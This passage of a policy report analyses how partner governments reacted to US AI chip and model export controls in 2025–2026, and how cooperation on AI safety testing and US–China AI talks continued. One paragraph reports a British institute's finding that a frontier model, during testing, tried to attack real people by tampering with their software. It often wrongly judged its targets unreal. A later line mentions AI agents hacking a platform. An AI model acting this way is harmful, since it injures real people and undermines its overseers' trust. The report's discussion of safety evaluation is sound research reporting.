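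Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying before the summit that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify". According to Kim, the British and Belgian governments also voiced concern. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, wrote more bluntly that Britain could not go on like this "and remain sovereign".

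Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told Al Jazeera that security risks from AI were a "shared challenge" and that any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners". He objected to one country deciding on restrictions alone and basing them on nationality, but he did not dispute that a powerful model might need restricting.

Much of the anger came from politicians who did not speak for a government. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those calling for AI sovereignty. Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the shutdown showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Aura Salla,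 another member of the Parliament, thought Europe was "better off without these models" because of the risk of cyberattacks.

As with the diffusion rule, the immediate loss was limited. AI Frontiers observed that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it rated comparable to Fable 5, and that most European businesses did not need the strongest Anthropic models. Cyber defence was the exception. Anthropic had earlier let 200 institutions in 15 countries use a preview of Mythos to look for software flaws, and defenders who lose such a model may miss flaws that attackers could find.

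The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Allied pressure may have helped, but the order also kept foreign employees of American labs from working on the models, which is why AI Frontiers had predicted it would not last. The French or Canadian government therefore cannot tell whether its protests achieved anything.

France and Canada had both been in the top tier of the diffusion rule, but in June 2026 they lost access on the same day and terms as every other country. Poland's leaders had wanted promotion to that tier in 2025, and the June order suggested that it offered less protection than they had thought. Even so, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models. This would bring back the ranking that had offended Poland, and the scheme's members would want to know what would stop Washington from suspending it.

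### The licence requirement of November 2026

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Singapore and Malaysia gave the clearest responses, but Indonesia and Thailand may have reacted differently.

**Singapore** avoided criticising the rule. On 17 November two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying it and talking to affected companies and the US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in San Francisco the same day that Singapore would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Asked whether the Megaspeed affair had harmed relations, Teo replied that people should look at the whole relationship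 and not "just one part of it, at one point in time".

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying on 17 November that Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies there use their chips, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. It had already done so in June 2025, when BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed's premises (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

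Wong also thought the economic effect would be manageable. Nvidia booked 22 per cent of its 2025 revenue in Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, because most went straight to other countries. Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the day after the announcement, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. Few countries get a meeting at that level so quickly, which is one reason Singapore had little to gain from a public quarrel.

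Wong is willing to criticise Washington when it suits Singapore. On 30 November, the prime minister called American claims about Singapore's excess industrial capacity "misguided and wrong". *US claims of Singapore’s excess capacity are ‘misguided and wrong’* (Subhani, 2026) reports that he also said in the same message that if the United States is determined to raise tariffs, it can always find new reasons to justify them. This is a complaint about assurance in Schelling's sense. Wong was talking about tariffs, not chips, but his government probably takes the same view of American reliability on both.

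**Malaysia** began by telling companies to comply, with the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, saying on 18 November that data centres should follow the American rules and that these would give investors "clear direction". AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysian data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. But on 18 November Johari's ministry was still asking the US embassy for official details of the rule, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had those details.

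Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally, and Johari also asked for the shipping documents, saying "We cannot simply accuse." The next day a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with the help of its customs service, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). By 1 December, Johari had asked Washington for the names of the companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rules without such records.

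On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had given President Trump the same message in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

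This was less of a clash with BIS than it sounds. Anwar described a condition that would let American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, while the November rule covers chips that enter Malaysia and the customers who use them. He seems to have been talking about wider trade negotiations, and in his answer he did not tell any data centre to keep a Chinese tenant against BIS's wishes. He also said Malaysia would go along with Washington's terms for American companies because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its electronics industry.

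**Brazil's** government said it was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to the headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The software association ABES warned on 17 November that the rule would raise costs and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones, and it urged the government to raise the matter with Washington. Brazil was the only Latin American country on the US list, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026).

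Brazil had reason to ask for an explanation. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that BIS did not name any Brazilian company involved in diversion or present evidence of a case in Brazil. The Brazilian government plans to spend about 1 billion reais on computing for AI, including a public supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced chips. Public buyers have no exemption, so a Brazilian federal laboratory could need American permission to buy chips, while an American company building a data centre in Brazil would not.

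Unlike the other two measures, the requirement had not ended in a retreat by early December.

### What the governments objected to

Most of the objections fall under four headings.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Poland's president and deputy prime minister; India; Israel; the Commission's spokesperson in 2026 | The same terms as other partners |
| Lack of notice or evidence | Poland's digital ministry; Malaysia's trade minister | Consultation beforehand, and shared records |
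| Loss of access | The two EU commissioners in 2025; Singapore's digital minister | Licences, or a guaranteed supply |
| Lost sovereignty | The prime ministers of France, Canada and Malaysia | Other suppliers, or limits on Washington's power to intervene |

The four categories are approximate. Gawkowski demanded chips as well as equal treatment, and Standerski's worry about the next administration fits none of the categories. Macron's main complaint was that Washington had acted alone.

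Complaints about rank are the easiest to settle, because Washington can promote a country without loosening any of its controls on China. They are also the least informative about a future treaty. Poland wanted to be closer to the United States and to buy more from it, and a government with those aims might well see a safety agreement as a way to gain standing. Steinberg and Tan's Chinese respondents hardly cared whether the United States had singled their country out, but Polish leaders plainly did. Allies may mind their rank more than rivals do because they expected a high one.

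A lack of notice matters more for incident-sharing agreements, which are useful only if each side warns the other early. A government that learned of a chip rule from the news may wonder whether it would hear about a dangerous model any sooner. The June order is a troubling precedent. If officials really had found a way around the safeguards of a model that foreigners were using, that was the kind of weakness an incident report should describe, but Washington cut off its partners' access without publicly explaining the danger. It may have told some governments privately, and there are good reasons not to publish a jailbreak, but its public actions gave allies little confidence that they would be warned first.

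Governments that complain about access still want what the United States sells, so they might sign an agreement that restored their supply. Teo's phrase "trusted access" suggests that kind of bargain.

Sovereignty complaints support the opposite conclusion. Lecornu and Carney talked about building or buying alternatives so that a future refusal would be less painful. The fear they described also applies directly to verification, since inspectors would give a foreign power more knowledge of the systems it can already switch off. Of these leaders, Lecornu came closest to saying that American good faith was not enough.

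Partner governments' objections shifted from their rank in 2025 towards sovereignty in 2026. This does not by itself show that repeated controls hardened opinion, because both the speakers and the measures had changed. France has wanted independence from American technology for decades, and a sudden loss of service is a stronger argument for independence than a cap that never took effect. Evidence of hardening would have to come from the same government reacting to similar measures a year apart.

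### What they said about safety cooperation

None of the leaders and ministers quoted above threatened to withhold cooperation on AI safety, and several called for more. Macron warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", and Regnier's description of a shared challenge implied that the Commission wanted to help address it. The models' dangers were a reason for governments to work together, although the order made that harder.

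Teo came closest to discussing a safety agreement. At the event in San Francisco, a day after BIS announced its rule, the minister compared AI with aviation, where manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share responsibility for safety. Teo wanted "a coalition of the willing" to begin, and cited a recent call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents.

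That proposal can be read as evidence either for or against the claim that controls erode trust. A country under a new American restriction kept arguing for incident-sharing, which counts against the idea that controls quickly make governments unwilling to discuss it. Yet the partners that Teo named did not include the United States. AI Frontiers likewise suggested in June that middle powers could align their model evaluations and incident monitoring as a step towards gaining more influence of their own. Argentina and Brazil had done something similar with their nuclear inspections. However, Singapore, Norway and Finland made their call before the November rule, so the rule cannot have caused it.

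Wong's offer to facilitate American checks is more concrete than any of these appeals. It concerns visits by foreign officials to private data centres, which verifying a safety agreement would also involve. But the offer does not show that Singapore is ready for a treaty. Singapore can decide on each check separately, the checks target companies suspected of wrongdoing, and Singapore keeps its access to chips in return. A safety agreement would require Singapore to accept inspections as a standing duty, possibly at sites that its own government uses.

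During the same investigations, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro, according to Ng. Malaysia similarly requested shipping documents and importers' names. Both governments were being asked to police a rule using information that Washington held but had not given them. American investigators may have wanted to protect open cases, but a government with this experience could reasonably expect that under an incident-sharing agreement it would give information and get none back. That expectation may damage trust more than the licence requirement itself.

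### How far complaints measure lost trust

Whether a government complains publicly depends on what it stands to gain as well as what it believes. Poland could protest in 2025 at little risk and might have won a better tier. Malaysia had to consider that BIS would soon be judging licence applications for its data centres. BIS had also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion", and a loud protest might have looked like tolerance.

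Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a government has lost trust in Washington or has not. Suppose Poland would complain with a probability of 90 per cent if it had lost trust and 70 per cent if it had not. Its complaint then raises the observer's estimate of lost trust from 50 per cent to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56 per cent.

For Malaysia, suppose the probabilities of a strong protest are 30 and 10 per cent. Its restraint lowers the estimate from 50 per cent to

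0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44 per cent.

Poland's anger and Malaysia's calm would each move the estimate by only about six points. A strong protest from Malaysia would have raised it to 75 per cent, because a government with that much to lose rarely protests without a serious reason. By the same reasoning, Wong's remark that Washington can always find new reasons for a tariff deserves more weight than Poland's anger, because Singapore was negotiating its tariff rate at the time.

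Complaining can even be a sign of confidence in Washington, because governments usually appeal to a partner they think will listen. A government that has given up on Washington may say nothing and look for another supplier. Polish ministers and EU commissioners all wanted a change that the next administration could make, and that administration dropped the rule four months later.

Domestic politics also makes these statements harder to interpret. Attal and Bruno Retailleau, who called the June order a warning that a dependent nation can be "unplugged overnight", are both running for the French presidency in 2027. Anwar was answering questions in parliament, where no prime minister wants to seem to take orders from abroad. Such statements may be aimed more at voters than at negotiators, but a leader who has publicly promised sovereignty will find it harder to let in American inspectors later.

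By June 2026, President Trump had also started a trade war and threatened to annex Greenland and to leave NATO, as Al Jazeera noted in its account of the reaction to the order. A European who called the United States an enemy that month was unlikely to be judging export law alone. David Smith, a specialist in American politics at the University of Sydney, explained the earlier unease over chips more narrowly, saying that past controls had covered things with direct military uses. That is not quite right, since CoCom's members argued for years over ordinary computers, but it helps explain why a limit on commercial AI felt new to governments that had never objected to controls on missile parts.

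Spending is harder to fake than a speech, though it can also mislead. Lecornu's announcement about Mistral committed the French state to a product, and came with the news that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir. An agency does not choose a new supplier for its intelligence data in four days, so it must have been preparing that decision before 12 June. The order made that week a good time for the government to announce it.

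## Whether partner governments kept working together on AI safety

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. These institutes worked together before the diffusion rule and have continued since. Their work together is more direct evidence of whether governments are willing to cooperate than a minister's speech or a new supercomputer.

### The network of government institutes

The institutes' main forum, an international network, first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, less than two months before BIS published the diffusion rule. Its mission statement, in ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

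Washington had a large say in who joined the network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy signed the network's founding statement in Seoul and were potential members. In September 2024, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member instead. Four months later, the diffusion rule let Germany and Italy buy unlimited chips but capped Kenya's purchases, so membership in the network did not match access to chips even at the start.

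The members presented their first joint test in San Francisco and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run that test on a Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the results. Singapore and Japan led a second exercise in February 2025, on how models behave in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Every founding member except the United States took part in it.

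At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute, which had lost "safety" from its own name six months earlier, hosted the meeting. The institute said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, in a statement from NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it.

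The work continued under the new name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. The guide covers how to choose a test, how to make two institutes' results comparable, and how to draw out everything a model can do. The list of ten members had not changed in 20 months.

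This is a good record, but the cooperation was undemanding because publishing a guide reveals no secrets. In its Seoul contribution, the Canadian institute argued for being open about methods but withholding jailbreak details and data on biological and cyber weapons. A real safety agreement would require governments to share some of that material.

### Capped and favoured members compared

If controls erode cooperation, the network members whose chip imports the diffusion rule capped should have cooperated less than the others. Among the foreign members, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain were in the favoured tier, Singapore and Kenya were in the capped tier, and the European Union's member states were split between the two.

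Singapore did more than most of the favoured members. It helped run the first test, before the rule existed, and helped lead both later exercises. Kenya did less but stayed in the network and joined the 2025 exercise on agents.

The comparison is still weak. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, and Kenya was unlikely to need close to 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. Singapore also has a capable institute and wants influence over AI standards, so it would have reason to lead regardless of its view of the US government.

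The network included only eight foreign countries, too few to support a firm conclusion in any case. If one had left for reasons unconnected with chips, there would have been a one in four chance that it was Singapore or Kenya. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if both had left and none of the six favoured countries had, since two random departures would be Singapore and Kenya only once in 28 times. It would be just as easy to miss a real effect. If the cap had given Singapore and Kenya each an even chance of leaving, both would still have stayed one time in four.

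The licence requirement of November 2026 should be a better test, because it is in force and covers Singapore but no other member of the network. If Singapore stops volunteering to lead joint exercises over the next year or two, while Japan and South Korea continue to do so, that would be evidence that the requirement reduced cooperation.

### Summits, the safety report and bilateral agreements

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about a month after BIS published the diffusion rule, around 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They included Singapore, Kenya, Poland and India, all from the rule's capped tier. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The chip rule is unlikely to explain Britain's refusal, since Britain was in the favoured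 tier. Because the United States did not sign, the capped countries' signatures do not show that they would have joined an agreement with it.

At the New Delhi summit a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration. It was voluntary and imposed no inspections or reporting duties that would have required the signatories to trust each other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out that month. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, which covers the scientific evidence on AI risks. About 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to support the second.

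Bilateral agreements require more of governments than declarations do. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to have their institutes test models together, and by the end of the year the institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. In the autumn of 2025, the Trump administration signed technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea that included cooperation between their institutes and the American one. That December it paused the British deal over unrelated trade disputes.

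All three of these countries had been in the favoured tier, which fits the claim that restricted governments cooperate less, but other differences could also explain why they signed. They are rich allies with working institutes, and Japan and South Korea, which were settling tariff disputes with Washington at the time, may have signed to protect their exports. Singapore, which was in the capped tier, had signed a testing memorandum with Britain in November 2024, before the rule, and kept working with the British institute afterwards.

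### Access to American models after June 2026

The order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directly interfered with safety work. According to AI Frontiers, the European Union had gained access to an earlier version of Mythos about two months after American organisations did. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost its access within days of Anthropic's offer. The order also cut off foreign cyber defenders and, according to Chatham House, safety institutes outside the United States. The US government partly lifted the order on 26 June, but it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies.

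It is unclear whether officials made any exception for the British institute in June. If they did not, the interruption was short, because the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. During one of those tests, the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. The institute investigated and published its findings in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were not real. The model also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

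A British government institute publicly described an embarrassing failure in its own testing, with lessons for American developers, four months after Washington had shut foreigners out of the same model. This is much like the disclosure an incident-sharing agreement would require, and Britain had no treaty duty to make it. However, this is only one example, and the institute exists to publish research of this kind.

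In September, the British institute lost access again when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects these models with a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that both companies keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them.

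*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports two reasons an American official gave for the US reviewing models before the UK institute. Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason is a reasonable precaution for a model that can find flaws in software, but it also means that allies would learn about a dangerous ability after Washington did, with their own systems exposed in the meantime.

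The September request was not an export control, but the June export order may explain why it worked. The British institute's access has always depended on companies agreeing to it, and a company that had lost two models to the June order had good reason to doubt that the request was optional. If the order did have this effect, controls can disrupt joint testing without changing any partner's opinion of Washington, because they make American companies cautious about working with foreigners. Crosignani and colleagues found the same caution among chip suppliers, which dropped Chinese customers they were still allowed to supply.

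The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's newest models by 1 December with their cyber safeguards switched off. Shared testing needs this deeper kind of access.

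| Date in 2026 | Access for foreign governments and institutes |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access to Mythos |
| 12 June | US order cuts foreigners off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | US lifts the order |
| July | British institute tests Mythos 5 |
| September | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1; White House asks that US tests come first |
| By 11 October | White House drops the request |
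| By 1 December | British institute has tested GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards |

There is no sign that any government cancelled or rewrote a testing agreement because of these interruptions. Britain was instead preparing to call for international regulation of AI as its access returned, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). It might have done so because it had concluded that American goodwill was too unreliable to depend on, or simply because it worried about stronger models. Britain also could not easily have retaliated, because an institute that refused to test American models would have few frontier models left to test.

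Britain, which was one of America's most favoured partners and had the most access to lose, suffered the clearest loss of joint testing. Exposure to chip controls had little to do with that loss.

### China's organisation and the UN bodies

Governments that distrusted Washington could also have chosen to cooperate elsewhere. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country had formally announced before then that it would join. Eight more had joined by early August, according to the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

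None of the 18 countries in the diffusion rule's favoured tier is on that list. It includes 27 of the roughly 150 countries in the capped tier (about 18 per cent) and ten of the 20-odd countries that could import no advanced chips (more than 40 per cent). The share that joined was higher in the groups that faced tighter restrictions.

This pattern, including Cuba and Belarus signing, would probably have appeared without any chip controls. Washington sorted countries partly by how closely they followed its policies, and governments that do not follow them are more likely to join an organisation that China leads.

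Of the five countries under the November licence requirement, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined WAICO, while Singapore and Thailand did not. That is three in five, compared with about one in six of the other capped countries. The requirement does not explain why the three joined, since they signed four months before BIS announced it, but the figures could easily be misread that way. Closeness to China could even have led to the requirement by making Washington more suspicious of them, although BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason.

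Several governments work with both sides. The table includes Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

| Country (all capped in 2025) | November 2026 licence requirement | Institute network | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
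| Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Thailand | Yes | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Kenya is the most useful case because it is the only member of the institute network that also joined WAICO. It was still in the network when the members met in Seoul, and it signed the Shanghai agreement the same month. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. These two governments joined the Chinese organisation in addition to taking part in American-backed work. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia were not members of the institute network, so their membership of WAICO does not show that they chose China over the network.

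WAICO also does not yet offer what a safety agreement would. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention inspections or testing. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europe against dismissing it. Joining probably requires little of a government and may bring Chinese training or technology, so membership is weak evidence of trust in Beijing too.

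The United Nations offers a forum that neither power controls. It has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, neither the panel nor the Dialogue can lead to binding rules, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Governments from every tier voted in favour, including close American allies in Europe and Asia. Allies that had been allowed unlimited chips were as willing as capped countries to go ahead over American objections. This suggests that their support for the panel did not depend on American chip policy.

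### Separating distrust from American withdrawal

The United States stayed out of the Paris statement, the third joint test, the second safety report and the UN panel, so its choices alone could explain a fall in cooperation during these years.

Joint work needs two willing governments. Suppose each is willing to take part in 90 per cent of the projects that someone proposes, and that they decide independently. Then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, go ahead. If Washington's willingness drops to 50 per cent, the share falls to

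0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent.

If the partner's willingness drops to 50 per cent instead, the result is also 45 per cent, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations by counting joint projects.

Projects without the United States are more informative about partners' interest in safety cooperation, because American reluctance cannot stop them. The other nine members of the institute network went ahead with the test of AI agents, and many of the same governments backed the safety report. These projects should have declined if partners had lost interest in safety cooperation generally, as Steinberg and Tan's idea of generalized reciprocity might suggest, but they did not. Because the United States was absent, however, the projects don't show whether partners would trust Washington.

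Partners' responses to US invitations they could refuse would be better evidence of their willingness to cooperate. Japan, South Korea and Britain accepted the technology deals of 2025. Singapore joined Pax Silica after the diffusion rule had placed it in the second tier, as did India and Israel, which had complained about their placement. But these arrangements offered trade or supplies, and none required a government to open its data centres to inspectors.

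Washington was becoming more interested in AI safety at home while it limited what foreign testers could see. In May 2026 it extended its testing of frontier models to Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In October a new task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. In July, before the dispute over British testing, Chatham House had argued that American policy on frontier AI was unpredictable and protectionist, and that this hindered international cooperation.

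The clearest evidence of lost trust would be a partner government refusing an American offer of joint testing and citing the controls as its reason. No such refusal is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that trust has held, because the United States made few such offers after 2024 and a diplomat declining one would probably cite a scheduling conflict instead.

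## Talks between the United States and China while controls tightened

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and again in September 2026, both times while BIS was enforcing chip controls on China. China is the main target of those controls, so if they ended safety talks anywhere, they should have ended talks with China. China has also publicly broken off security talks with Washington before, whereas a partner government can quietly turn down an American invitation.

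### Controls and talks side by side

| Period | Controls and other pressure | Talks and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2024 | US imposes chip controls on China, then reinforces them | AI talks in Geneva, 14 May 2024 |
| July 2024 | US continues arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends nuclear arms-control talks |
| November to December 2024 | US adds chip controls; China bans exports of three minerals to the US | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 16 November |
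| May 2026 | US sanctions some Chinese companies but clears H200 sales to others | Beijing summit, with an agreement to hold AI talks |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models | AI talks, about 20 September; agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, 25–26 September |
| October 2026 | US tells civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | None announced |
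| November 2026 | US issues its chip rule on the 16th, in force from the 19th | Shenzhen meeting, 19 November |

In Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that more than two years then passed without another official conversation on AI.

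On 17 July 2024, two months after the AI talks in Geneva, China suspended consultations on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The consultations had begun only the previous November, and their suspension showed that China would stop talks on one subject over a grievance about another. China made no similar announcement about AI talks and chip controls, although no second round of AI talks took place while President Biden was in office. This suggests that China objects less to chip controls than to arms sales to Taiwan, or that it values AI talks more than nuclear ones. The second explanation is plausible because the United States, which has a much larger arsenal, had wanted the nuclear talks more than China did, so China lost little by suspending them.

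Four months after the suspension, Presidents Biden and Xi still affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 2 December 2024, 16 days after that statement, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Neither government withdrew the statement, though keeping it did not require either to do anything.

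The Beijing summit of May 2026 is a poor test of whether talks survive tighter controls, because the United States was tightening some restrictions on China while easing others. Around the summit, Washington sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil and three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The White House also accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). But shortly after the leaders met, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies, according to CFR.

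AI had a low profile at that summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's account explicitly mentioned technology competition. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

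The September talks followed a sharper dispute. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's model, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation groundless, and less than two weeks later its officials joined the talks on AI safety.

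### The incident channel

Each government's public statement describes the September agreement in two or three sentences. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The statements differ on timing and terminology. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's English text still used "AI".

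American officials have described the channel's scope in several ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated it, first proposed notifications of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The White House text five days later covered "SI incidents" of any kind. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

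The public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and whether anyone has to answer. Suppose OpenAI agents broke into a Chinese cloud company's servers, much as 700 of them hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026. American officials would have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report, which Chinese agency to contact, and whether to call before OpenAI had finished investigating. If they did not call, Beijing could not tell whether they were hiding the break-in or had not noticed it.

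Earlier lines of communication between the two governments have failed during crises. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

The United States and the Soviet Union put more in writing. Their 1963 hotline memorandum specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. An equivalent agreement on AI would need a list of reportable incidents, a deadline for reporting them and a named office on each side.

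The agreement's lack of detail does not prove distrust. Bessent disclosed the American proposal on 20 September, only five days before the White House announced the agreement, and the governments may since have settled details in private. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could build the channel without first establishing strategic trust, as long as they accepted that they shared vulnerabilities. He suggested designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

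Xiao proposes a similarly modest start, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, but notes that governments have the authority to manage a crisis while companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI. Two ministries could therefore exchange a warning that neither fully understood. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, likewise thought the proposal lacked a role for private companies.

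### Safety talks inside trade talks

The September conversation on AI was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue held through those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

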